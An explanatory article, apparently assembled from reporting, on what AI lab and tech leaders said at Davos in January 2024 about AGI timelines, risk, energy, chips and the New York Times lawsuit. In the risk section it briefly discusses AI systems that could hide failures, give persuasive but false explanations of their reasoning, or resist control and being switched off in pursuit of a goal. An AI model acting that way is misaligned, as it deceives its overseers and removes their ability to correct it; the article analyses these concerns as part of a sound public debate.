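# What AI lab and tech leaders said at Davos in January 2024

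## Who spoke about AI at Davos in January 2024, and in what setting?

The World Economic Forum brings politicians and business leaders together every January in Davos, Switzerland. Artificial intelligence (AI) was the favourite subject at its 2024 meeting. Whiting (2024) wrote in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, a round-up for the Forum's website, that barely an hour went by without a mention of it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, came for the first time. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg of Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Mustafa Suleyman of the start-up Inflection AI also spoke, some in the Forum's own sessions and some at events that news companies ran nearby. They discussed how soon machines might equal people at mental work, how dangerous that would be, how much electricity and data it would take, and who should control it.

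### The Forum and the events around it

Klaus Schwab, a professor, started the meetings in 1971 as the European Management Symposium to promote the idea that companies should serve their employees, suppliers and wider community as well as their shareholders. Politicians joined in 1974, and the organisation became the World Economic Forum in 1987 (Markovitz and Feingold, 2022, *What is Davos?*). Attendance is by invitation. The main guests are the heads of about 1,000 partner companies. Ministers, heads of international organisations, academics and a smaller number of people from charities and trade unions also attend. Fortune (2026) put annual company membership at roughly $75,000 to $758,000, with a separate charge for each delegate's badge that reached $35,000 in 2025. Rebecca Riddell of the charity Oxfam America, which sends people to Davos to press other attendees, called the meeting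 a place for needed dialogue at best and "not a democratic space".

The 2024 meeting, the 54th, ran from 15 to 19 January. Its theme was "Rebuilding Trust", which Schwab explained by pointing to "a fractured world and growing societal divides" in a World Economic Forum press release, *Rebuilding Trust* (2024). The organisers expected more than 60 heads of state and government, but somewhat fewer seem to have come, judging by Feingold's later article, *Over 50 heads of state and government attended Davos 2024* (2024). The meeting had close to 3,000 participants and more than 450 sessions, over 200 of which the Forum planned to stream to the public.

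Far more people travel to Davos than the Forum invites. *The Insider's Guide to Davos* (Vanham, 2025) estimated that the following year's meeting would draw 3,000 official participants and about 20,000 others. Most of the official programme takes place in the Congress Centre, inside a security perimeter. Outside it, consultancies, technology firms and news companies rent hotel rooms, shops and cafés along the main street, the Promenade, as temporary venues. These hosts plan and pay for their own events, and the Forum has no involvement in many of them. Many visitors hold only a hotel badge. *A global development insider's guide to Davos* (Donback, 2024) explained that this badge does not admit them to the Congress Centre. Swissinfo reported that the Forum later decided to accredit some side events while keeping them separate from the official programme.

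Altman made three of his four main Davos appearances outside the official programme, at Bloomberg House, at Axios House and in a joint interview with Nadella for The Economist. The Axios event, for example, was a lunchtime reception on 17 January at which Axios journalists interviewed Altman, Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. The chip maker Qualcomm sponsored the reception, and its chief executive said in a segment that Axios (2024) labelled as sponsored content that AI models would soon run on phones, PCs and cars. Companies also promoted their products in the Congress Centre, where Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, told the audience of an official panel that the Forum app on their phones ran on his company's AI.

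The two settings also left different records. The Forum published speech-recognition transcripts of its sessions and warned that they may contain errors. In one, Suleyman describes his company's models as "objectively better than Lambda2", by which he must have meant Llama 2, the model Meta had released the summer before. Axios published selected quotations, and The Economist kept its full recording for subscribers. Speakers had little time in either setting. Altman's panel had 45 minutes for five people, and so did LeCun's, according to the timings in Digital Watch's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024). That averages nine minutes each, before subtracting time for questions, which helps explain why some of the week's boldest claims came with so little argument.

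### AI in January 2024

Most of the talk was about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. LeCun described how developers make them in a session that the World Economic Forum transcribed. They remove some of the words from a text and train a gigantic neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells) to put them back. For models like ChatGPT, they remove only the last word, so the network learns to continue a text. The network processes and produces text in units called tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Training takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs).

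Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Meta let anyone download and adapt the weights of Llama 2, which made it an open model, though the Davos speakers usually said "open source". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, was closed because the company kept the weights private and sold access through its service. Speakers also constantly mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. They had no agreed definition of it, and Clegg complained that every data scientist gives a different one.

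When the meeting opened, ChatGPT was almost 14 months old, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were current, and people still often joked about the models' mistakes. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister, recalled asking ChatGPT whether Jeremy Hunt was a good Chancellor of the Exchequer. It answered that he was not the Chancellor, and gave the same answer after he corrected it. At a dinner Benioff attended the night before, an AI system said one of the guests was on the board of a hospital she had no connection with. Governments had only just begun to act on AI. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety a few days later. In December, European Union negotiators had reached a political deal on the AI Act, which still awaited final sign-off (Chan and Keaten, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was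 ‘sort of just neglected’*). China already had interim rules for generative AI, the branch of AI that produces text, images or code.

### The speakers

Three official panels and one official conversation supply most of what the AI leaders said on the Forum's own stages. "The Expanding Universe of Generative Models", on 16 January, was the technical one. Its moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, said the places had gone in 30 seconds, and he introduced the five panellists by what each had first contributed to the field:

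- LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks.
- Kai-Fu Lee applied machine learning to speech recognition and now had a model company, 01.AI.
- Andrew Ng worked out how to use GPUs for AI on a large scale.
- Daphne Koller was an early user of Bayesian models, which reason with probabilities, and had gone on to found Insitro, a company that applies AI to drug discovery.
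- Aidan Gomez helped invent the transformer, the network design that supplies the T in ChatGPT, and ran Cohere, which builds language models for businesses.

Later that afternoon Nadella had half an hour on stage with Schwab.

The two panels on 18 January mixed technologists with politicians. In "Technology in a Turbulent World", Fareed Zakaria of CNN questioned Altman, Benioff, Hunt, Julie Sweet of the consultancy Accenture and Albert Bourla of the drug company Pfizer. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin moderated "Hard Power of AI", where Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, appeared with the Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar, the Austrian minister Karoline Edtstadler and Ukraine's foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba.

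| Speaker | Role in January 2024 | Event | Date | Role since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Interview at Bloomberg House | 16 January | Same post in 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta; professor, New York University | "The Expanding Universe of Generative Models" | 16 January | Left Meta at the end of 2025 to found the start-up AMI Labs |
| Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI; head of AI Fund | Same panel | 16 January | Same posts in 2025 |
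| Daphne Koller | Chief executive, Insitro | Same panel | 16 January | Same post in 2025 |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Founder, 01.AI | Same panel | 16 January | Still leading 01.AI in 2025 |
| Aidan Gomez | Chief executive, Cohere | Same panel | 16 January | Same post in 2025 |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Conversation with Klaus Schwab | 16 January | Same post in 2026 |
| Sam Altman | As above | Interview at Axios House | 17 January | As above |
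| Sam Altman and Satya Nadella | As above | Joint interview with The Economist | 17 January | As above |
| Sam Altman | As above | "Technology in a Turbulent World" | 18 January | As above |
| Nick Clegg | President of global affairs, Meta | "Hard Power of AI" | 18 January | Left Meta in 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Inflection AI | Same panel | 18 January | Joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its new AI division |

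Altman was still running OpenAI two years later, when *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on him. Nadella spoke at Davos again as Microsoft's chief executive in January 2026, according to AI Magazine's *WEF* (2026). Meta has lost both of its speakers. A year after the 2024 meeting, the speaker list in Digital Watch's *Can National Security Keep Up with AI?* (2025) described Clegg as Meta's "outgoing" president of global affairs. Suleyman moved soonest, and was working for Nadella two months after the 2024 meeting.

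All five panellists on 16 January had a professional stake in AI, and none of the three panels included a researcher who mainly studies its dangers. The moderators, and to some extent the politicians, therefore had to ask the awkward questions. The absence of such a researcher mattered less for claims about how models learn, because LeCun and Koller could correct each other, and did. When Altman spoke about safety on 18 January, nobody on stage with him was in a position to test the details.

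### Altman's dismissal and what he said about it

Altman attracted curiosity partly because OpenAI's board had dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its directors. The board temporarily replaced him with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. More than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came back. Murati's name was first on the letter. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was also near the top, though he had sat on the board and had reportedly been a key figure in the dismissal. He now publicly regretted his part. Microsoft, which had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal. Pringle (2024) told the story during the Davos week in *Sam Altman admits being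 pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*. Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024) gave a different explanation, tracing the tension to an internal debate over growth versus guardrails.

At Bloomberg House, Altman said the decision had left him "super confused" and that he had not thought of returning until some board members called the next morning. He then lost patience and asked whether the audience really wanted to hear about "the soap opera" rather than AGI. At Axios House, he joked that 2023 had taught him something about board members.

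Altman was more forthcoming on the official panel, where Zakaria saved the question for the last 42 seconds and Altman ran over time. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he describes two lessons. The first came from neglecting OpenAI's board. The company had known that the board was too small and lacked the necessary experience, but 2023 had been so wild that "we sort of just neglected it". The second was that everybody's character gets "plus 10 crazy points" with every step towards very powerful AI, because the stakes and the stress go up. He called the November crisis a microcosm of this and probably not the most stressful thing OpenAI would ever face, and he concluded that companies should spend more time thinking about the strange ways things can go wrong. He also said he had learned that OpenAI would be fine without him.

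This is the account of the man the board had dismissed, and it omits the directors' complaint about his candour. The size of the board and the strain of approaching AGI may both have contributed, but neither explains why these directors made this decision. His remark at Bloomberg House that the board "did have all of the power there" is also hard to reconcile with the outcome. The board had the formal power to remove him and used it, but within a week the staff, backed by Microsoft, had made the decision impossible to sustain. That reversal was at least as relevant to an audience that had come to discuss trust as his point about the strain of approaching AGI.

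### What others put on the agenda

Speakers from outside the technology companies worried mainly about jobs. Gita Gopinath, the second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented a new IMF estimate that 40% of the world's workers are "exposed" to AI. She said about half of them would become more productive and the other half "will have a hard time", perhaps through lower wages or displacement. That second group amounts to about one in five workers worldwide. The accountancy firm PwC released a survey of 4,700 chief executives as the meetings began, in which 14% thought generative AI would force them to lay off staff in the near term. When Sorkin asked Varadkar about the week's reports on employment, Varadkar said he did not believe them. He argued that new technology had always made some jobs obsolete and created others, though he allowed that this might be the first exception.

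In his address, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called the "runaway development of AI without guard rails" an existential threat. He accused powerful technology companies of pursuing profit with little regard for human rights, privacy or the effects on society. But he also asked governments to work urgently with those companies to manage the risks of the models the companies were already building.

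China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke on 16 January, the same day as LeCun and Nadella. *Davos 2024 Day 2* (Markovitz, 2024) reports that he described AI as a double-edged sword and offered to "step up communication and cooperation with all parties" on governing it. Li said that human beings must control the machines and that there should be a red line AI development must not cross, but he did not say where that line lay.

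## How close, and how dangerous, did they think human-level AI was?

The company heads disagreed about how soon anyone would build AI powerful enough to need Li's red line. Altman expected AGI fairly soon and told people not to worry much about its arrival. LeCun thought the industry was building the wrong kind of system. Suleyman thought AGI was so far off that he would not speculate about its consequences, but he expected AI to be able to run a small business within five years.

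### Altman's quieter AGI

At Bloomberg House, Altman said AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would "change the world much less than we all think", and that it would change jobs less than people think too. The next day he told The Economist that the world would "freak out for two weeks" and then people would go back to what they were doing. VentureBeat (2024), which reported both interviews, also quoted him calling AGI "surprisingly continuous", with OpenAI releasing a much better model each year and people adjusting as they went.

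Altman gave his fullest argument about work on the official panel, where he said that people care about what other people do and offered chess as proof. Commentators thought chess was finished when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he said, but it has never been more popular, and almost nobody watches two AIs play each other. He expected everyone's job to become more like his own, which is deciding what to do and getting others to do it. Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, thought nobody on the panel had a convincing answer. Chess is a weak guide because its spectators want to see people play, while a company that needs its invoices processed doesn't care who does it.

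Altman himself also undercut the modest forecast. Disconnect (2024), a blog critical of the technology industry, pointed out that later in the Bloomberg interview he imagined the cost of cognition falling by "a factor of a thousand or a million" and anyone being able to start a company with "10,000 great virtual employees". "This is going to happen," he said. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview*, he asked his Davos listeners to imagine GPT-5 improving on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and he expected the world to change faster and faster. Both forecasts can be right only if AGI is a fairly low level of ability that machines soon far exceed, so that little changes when they reach it and a great deal changes afterwards.

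Altman told The Economist that nobody agrees on a definition of AGI any more. OpenAI's charter defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mattered commercially because once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft's licence would not cover the new system. When The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pressed Altman on this with Nadella sitting beside him, Altman said the board would need time to reconsider, and that he hoped to go on selling the technology.

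The tone had been less calm in February 2023, when Altman wrote in an OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". In the same post, OpenAI promised to "operate as if these risks are existential", a line quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post that collects such statements. VentureBeat noted that the change of tone came after most of the directors responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI had left. Disconnect argued more harshly that Altman's earlier talk of extinction had distracted people from existing harms, in policing and social services for example, and had helped OpenAI to influence regulation. In its view, he no longer needed to scare people because regulation was less of a threat and his own position was secure.

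That is a plausible account of his incentives, but it would fit almost anything he said, since it would explain his alarm in 2023 as lobbying and his calm in 2024 as salesmanship. Two days after the Bloomberg interview, he also said on the official panel that AI could go very wrong, which doesn't fit this account well.

*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Altman was saying the world was already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. If he was right, his 2024 forecast held up, because AGI arrived and people carried on. But the same week Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. By that definition, AGI had not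 arrived, so the forecast could not yet be tested.

### LeCun's sum

Thompson opened the technical panel on 16 January by asking whether AI would keep improving at the pace of the previous two years or reach a plateau. LeCun said that large language models were saturating, because developers were already training them on practically all the public text on the internet. He then compared that text with what a small child sees. The World Economic Forum transcript garbles some of the figures, but he repeated them in other interviews and they are easy to reconstruct:

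- **Text:** 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes each = 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need between 150,000 and 200,000 years to read it.
- **Vision:** 16,000 waking hours in the first four years × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerve = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

The child has taken in more than 50 times as much data. LeCun added that the child is "way smarter" than the biggest models.

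The sum does show that a learner can get far more raw data from the world than from the internet's text. Video was also plentiful (LeCun said that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes), but researchers lacked a way to make machines learn from it.

It is much weaker as an explanation of why children are clever. Most of the twenty megabytes sent each second repeats what the eye sent a moment before. A child who stares at a wall for one minute receives 1.2 billion bytes, as much data as 600 million tokens of text, and learns almost nothing. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, and they still learn to talk and reason.

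On 26 January, a TIME interviewer put a related objection to LeCun, that text encodes the whole history of human knowledge while a four-year-old's eyes supply only basic facts about a three-dimensional world. LeCun replied that the vast majority of human knowledge never gets into text. He said people acquire it as babies, before they can speak, and models make stupid mistakes because they lack it. He may be right, but his argument then depends on the kind of knowledge vision supplies and very little on the ratio of 50 to 1.

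The sum also includes only data that a learner receives passively. Children also learn by grabbing things, dropping them and seeing what happens. A language model can write a program, run it and learn from the error message, which gives it information that wasn't in the 10 trillion tokens. It can also look facts up or use a calculator, so it doesn't need to have learned everything in training.

### The world model

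LeCun's proposed remedy was to build systems that predict in "abstract representation space". Language models learn by filling in missing words, and the obvious next step was to delete parts of images or videos and train a network to fill those in. LeCun had worked on video prediction for nine years and said this did not work. Thompson gave the example of a dropped pen, which people know will fall even though they can't predict exactly how it will twist. A system that predicts every pixel must also get the twisting right, which LeCun thought was too complicated. In an abstract representation, a system could record that the pen ends up on the floor and ignore the rest.

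With such representations, a developer could build what LeCun called a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. By chaining these predictions, a machine can compare sequences of actions before doing anything and choose one that reaches its goal. In a podcast interview that the World Economic Forum recorded at Davos, LeCun called this "objective-driven AI" and said that the plans could also be required to satisfy guardrails that keep the system safe. He admitted he could not show an example because it did not work yet. The necessary breakthroughs might take one year or ten. He told the panel that once they came, "nobody in their right mind" would keep using the present type of language model.

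### What the rest of the panel would have added

Nobody on the panel thought progress was about to stop. Lee expected it to slow a little, but pointed out that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had risen from the 40s and 50s to 90 in two years. He called the test roughly a measure of intelligence. Gomez thought progress might accelerate. When Thompson asked him what he would do with twice the computing power, Gomez said he would double the size of his model.

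Gomez nevertheless agreed with LeCun that continuing with current methods would not be enough to reach AGI. He said a model stops learning once its developer releases it, so it learns nothing from its users. He also said that companies could once improve a model by hiring anyone to correct it, but had come to need master's students and then PhDs, and would at some point run out of people who knew more than the model. He proposed letting models practise against each other and learn from experience in the real world.

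Koller thought that even video would not be enough, because babies learn cause and effect by intervening in the world. Language models, she said, were "just doing associations". She wanted AI systems to design experiments, such as dropping a pen or putting five chemicals into a cell. LeCun replied that a world model would understand causality because it would predict the effects of actions. The two positions are closer than they sounded, but Koller's also requires letting a system act so that it can learn effects reliably, which in biology takes laboratories and time.

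Ng and Lee proposed fixing the existing models. Ng said that a language model does better when it has a scratchpad on which to work through a problem, just as people multiply large numbers much better with pencil and paper than in their heads. He also described agents that could take an instruction, "go off and do work for you for half an hour" and return with the results, though he said they were not totally working yet. Lee wanted to connect models to a search engine to stop them inventing facts, and to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha to handle mathematics. He conceded that this was inelegant, but as the head of a start-up he was happy to leave world models to universities and large laboratories.

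The repairs made language models much more capable. In January 2026, Fortune reported that the software company Cursor had used a swarm of OpenAI-powered agents to build and run a web browser for a week without human help. Kahn wrote that month that AI systems had also begun to solve difficult equations and tackle unproved mathematical conjectures. Hassabis thought coming up with important new conjectures would be much harder.

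LeCun has not changed his mind. Kahn reports that at Davos in 2026, he said language models had succeeded "because language is easy". He said the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere showed what these models were missing. He called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" and said he could not imagine building agents that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. His new company is trying to train world models on video.

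LeCun was right in 2024 that developers were running short of new public text, and Gomez's search for ever more expert teachers was a sign of it. But LeCun was wrong if he meant that systems built on language models were near the limit of what they could do. They have since planned and carried out long pieces of work, which he had told TIME they could do only where they had been trained to. His argument about the physical world has held up better. Hassabis, who runs one of the leading developers of such models, still thought in January 2026 that AGI needed perhaps one or two more breakthroughs, and the gaps he listed included continual learning, long-term memory and better planning. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a rival developer, expected AI to do all the work of software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields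 within two.

### Suleyman's $100,000 test

Suleyman wanted to measure what AI systems can do rather than argue about intelligence, which he called a "pretty unclear, hazy concept". Alan Turing proposed the traditional test in 1950. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and Suleyman thought chatbots had more or less done so. In his book *The Coming Wave*, he proposed a new test in which an AI gets $100,000 and must make $1 million on Amazon within a few months.

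An audience member asked him when a system would pass. He described an AI that could invent a product, have it manufactured, market it and sell it at a profit. He predicted in the World Economic Forum session that such abilities would be cheap and widely available "in the next five years, certainly before the end of the decade". The earlier deadline is January 2029.

This test of ability is more useful than a vague definition of AGI because it requires a long chain of practical decisions and ends in a number. But a mediocre seller can get lucky with one product, so an evaluator would need many attempts and a comparison with people who started with the same money. The test would also become harder to pass if Suleyman's prediction came true. If everyone had a cheap AI entrepreneur, those entrepreneurs would compete with each other, and very few would multiply their money by ten, however capable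 they were. His forecast could therefore come true in the sense he cared about, that AI "completely changes the economy", without the typical agent ever passing.

### How dangerous they thought it was

Zakaria asked Altman why people such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates were wrong to be so worried. Altman said they were not "guaranteed to be wrong" and that it was easy to imagine that the technology "could go very wrong". He thought it was good that people were afraid. His remedy was iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models so that institutions have time to respond and companies can correct their mistakes while the stakes are still small.

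That works for problems that show up early. It offers much less protection against a failure that appears only once a system is very capable, or that the system can hide, because earlier releases would have given no warning. Altman came close to conceding this when he discussed alignment. He said OpenAI had made "massive progress" between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in getting models to follow a set of values, but he did not think existing techniques would "scale all the way to much more powerful systems". New ones would have to be invented, which implied that OpenAI did not yet know how to control the systems it was working towards.

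Altman was more hopeful about understanding what models do. He told Zakaria that he cannot inspect the 100 trillion synapses in another person's brain, but he can ask for that person's reasons and judge whether they make sense. He said AI systems would likewise explain "the steps from A to B" in ordinary language. The comparison is a good one, but it is less comforting than he made it sound, because people often give sensible reasons that are not their real ones. A model's explanation is useful as a safety check only if the steps it writes down are the ones that produced its answer, and a model could learn to write persuasive explanations simply because people reward them. Altman also said researchers would be able to "X-ray the brain of an AI" better than a human brain. That kind of check would have to catch the cases in which the stated reasons are false.

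He also saw a danger in AI becoming more reliable. People cope well with a tool they know is unreliable, he said, and the hardest part comes when it is right 99.99% of the time "and you let your guard down".

Benioff feared an "AI Hiroshima" but did not say how one might happen. Suleyman argued that AI lowers the cost of gathering information and acting on it, and that general-purpose technologies always spread, so in time everybody would have powers that only organisations have now. He called this "massively destabilizing". The danger he described requires only a large number of people with conflicting aims and capable tools, not AGI or a machine with its own aims. He thought developers could remove some abilities from their models, such as helping an untrained person make anthrax. He considered autonomous and general systems more dangerous than narrow ones with a person in charge.

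Clegg, who wanted to calm the debate, said on the same panel that the models were "more stupid than many people assume". He said they could not reason or plan, did not know the meaning of the words they produced and were "versatile autocomplete systems". In a post for Meta that week, *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (Clegg, 2024), he called them "vast databases with a gigantic autocomplete capacity".

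Autocomplete is a fair description of how developers train a language model, but it leaves open what the model learns. Gomez said on the Forum's podcast that models learn translation, coding and reasoning because they need them to predict the next word well. Clegg accepted that systems with "an autonomy and agency of their own" would be different, but he thought the industry was nowhere near building them. Of everything the speakers said about capabilities, that judgment now looks the least accurate.

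LeCun was the most sceptical. At an AI safety side event described in Lakera's *AI Safety Unplugged*, he said "we're nowhere near human-level intelligence", and a week after Davos he told TIME that the idea of AI as an existential risk was "preposterous". He argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that drive, he said, because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans, which live alone, lack it. He added that people will set the goals of AI systems and would be foolish to include domination. When the interviewer asked what would happen if somebody did so anyway, LeCun said good AIs would take down the bad ones, as the police do with criminals.

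This is a good reply to people who imagine a machine that craves power, but most researchers who worry about extinction have a different concern. A capable planner could resist control without any drive to dominate, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. LeCun's own proposal makes this concern more pressing, since objective-driven AI is designed to plan how to reach its goal. Its safety would depend on whether its designers had written the right guardrails. He accepted that getting them right would be a "long, arduous process", but he was confident largely because he expected it to be gradual, with time to fix each version before the next.

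Some participants left Davos with the impression that talk of existential risk from AI was dying down. Ng (2024), in *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, wrote that in many hours of conversation about regulation he had heard only one person mention human extinction, and he hoped the fear was fading. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar also saw the discussion moving from existential risk to practical uses, according to GZERO Media's *Davos 2024* (2024). They may have been right about the mood around them, although Guterres, Altman and Benioff all raised the possibility of catastrophe on the main stages. But the mood at a business meeting is poor evidence about the risk, and it did not last. Fortune (2026) reported in July that politicians in London were calling the race to superintelligence an existential risk.

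## What did they say AI would need in energy, chips and training data?

Altman and Nadella both expected AI to use far more electricity, but only Altman thought this would require inventing a better way to produce it. At Bloomberg House on 16 January, he said people still didn't appreciate how much energy AI would need and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough". He meant nuclear fusion or "radically cheaper solar" power with storage, according to the longer quotation in Fortune (2024). Nadella told Schwab the same day that he could accept computing's share of the world's power doubling.

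### Altman's energy breakthrough

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, and no commercial power station runs on it yet. Altman also wished the world would embrace fission, the process used in existing nuclear plants, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He expected AI to drive investment in new energy supply. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) quotes him as saying that none of the technologies able to meet the demand "are the ones that are burning carbon".

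Altman had a large personal stake in fusion. In 2021 he put $375 million of his own money into Helion Energy, an American company trying to build a fusion plant. Helion had since agreed to supply electricity to Microsoft. He invested before ChatGPT existed, so he probably believed in fusion well before he could use the AI boom to justify it. But he would still profit if investors came to agree with him.

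The claim is hard to test because Altman did not say how much electricity AI would need, or what he meant by "there". Popular Science's *Sam Altman* criticized the lack of open data for checking his predictions. If he meant only that AI would need a lot of cheap, clean power, few people would disagree. If he meant that AI could not advance much without a new source of energy, he was wrong about the next three years. The models of 2026 are vastly more capable than GPT-4, and nobody trained them on Helion's electricity, since its agreement with Microsoft set 2028 as the start of deliveries. He may still be right about a much larger build-out.

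His remark about carbon has held up less well. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that coal and gas generated more than half of the electricity data centres used.

### Nadella's answer to Schwab

Schwab asked Nadella whether AI's energy use would become environmentally unsustainable and so limit the technology. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Nadella put computing's share of the world's power at "around 2 to 3% today" and considered what the world would get in return if that share doubled. He said the cost per token was falling as fast as in "the best days of Moore's Law", the long run of steady improvement in computer chips, and that cheap AI could squeeze 250 years of chemistry into 25. As an example, he had already told Schwab about Microsoft's announcement the week before that its model MatterGen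 and an American national laboratory had found a material for a battery with 70% less lithium. He also said Microsoft was one of the largest buyers of renewable energy, and that its purchases stimulated demand for wind, solar and nuclear power.

Nadella's figure was roughly right, if a little high, though he may have been counting networks and other equipment as well as data centres. The IEA estimated that month that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together had used almost 2% of the world's electricity in 2022. In its 2025 report, it put data centres alone at about 1.5% in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the total. The doubling Nadella supposed was close to that forecast.

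The point about cost per token is weaker. A token can get cheaper because chips improve or because companies accept lower profits, and only some of these changes save electricity. Greater use can also cancel out the savings. If each token takes a tenth of the energy but people use twenty times as many, electricity consumption doubles. Use has grown, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI said more than a billion people were using its models each week.

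A world average also doesn't show where the demand is concentrated. In April 2024, Ami Badani of the chip designer Arm said AI could use a quarter of all American power by the end of the decade, Fortune reported. Her company sells energy-saving chip designs, so she had a reason to stress the problem. But even a much smaller share would be a serious matter for the towns and grids that had to supply it.

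Buying renewable energy does not solve the problem either. A contract for a wind farm's output adds clean power only if nobody would have built the farm without it, and a data centre also needs electricity when the wind drops.

Both men thought AI was worth the electricity and would help pay for cleaner supply, and neither suggested using less of it. They disagreed about whether existing technology was enough. So far Nadella has been closer to right, though fossil fuels have met more of the demand than he implied.

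### Chips

Altman called "intelligence", meaning compute, and energy the two important currencies of the future, according to *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, the Ben's Bites newsletter's paraphrase of the Bloomberg interview.

The day after the Forum closed, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* that Altman wanted to raise billions of dollars for a worldwide network of chip factories. He feared that there would be too few chips for AI to spread widely, and he thought the industry had to start building immediately to have enough near the end of the decade. He had discussed raising $8 billion to $10 billion from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and had also discussed funding with the Japanese investor SoftBank. His dismissal from OpenAI in November interrupted the project, but he resumed it when he returned.

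This plan was unusual. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips but pay specialist manufacturers to make them, because a single advanced factory can cost tens of billions of dollars. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported that by February the sum had grown to as much as $7 trillion, enough for more than 230 factories at $30 billion each. A year after Davos, OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a separate project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. That was a fourteenth of the larger figure, but it still relied on demand for compute continuing to grow.

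### The New York Times lawsuit

OpenAI could buy electricity and chips, but it had taken much of its training data from the web without asking. Three weeks before Davos, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Bergen (2023) reported on 27 December that the newspaper accused them of using millions of copyrighted articles to train chatbots. According to DW's *ChatGPT*, the Times said the companies wanted to "free-ride" on its investment in journalism and build substitutes for it.

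The complaint included examples of a chatbot producing "near-verbatim excerpts" from articles that normally require a subscription. These mattered because if ChatGPT could reproduce an article, it might also be distributing copies, which is a separate issue from how OpenAI had trained its models.

The Times named no exact sum but wrote of billions of dollars in damages. According to Newser, it also sought a permanent ban on using its work and the destruction of every model and training set that contained it. The demand for destruction was the most threatening because a developer cannot simply remove one newspaper's work from a finished model's weights, so OpenAI would probably have had to retrain its models from scratch.

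On 8 January, OpenAI replied that the Times was "not telling the full story" and blamed a "rare bug" for the exact quotations (Metz 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*). In a February court filing, it accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the model to repeat articles.

### What Altman told Zakaria

On the official panel ten days after that first reply, Zakaria asked Altman whether everyone who wrote the training data should be paid, "whether it's newspapers or comedians". Altman began by saying that he had thought negotiations with the New York Times were productive, that OpenAI had wanted to pay the paper "a lot of money" to display its content, and that he had learned of the lawsuit by reading about it in the Times. Computing's *New York Times sues OpenAI, Microsoft* reported that the newspaper said it had approached both companies in April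 2023 seeking an "amicable resolution". The accounts are compatible, since two sides can talk politely for eight months and still disagree widely on price.

Altman said that if a user asked ChatGPT what had happened at Davos that day, OpenAI would like to show reporting from the Times or The Wall Street Journal, link to it and pay for it. But training on the Times was not a priority. "We actually don't need to train on their data," he said, because no single source made much difference.

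By volume, he was right. The Times now claims about six million articles in the case. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the 10 trillion in LeCun's comparison with a child's eyesight. But a model may learn more from articles that professionals have checked and edited than from an equal amount of random web text, and OpenAI once made a special effort to get such articles. According to the publishers' 2026 brief, described by PPC Land, it obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The licence covered only non-commercial education, research and development in linguistics.

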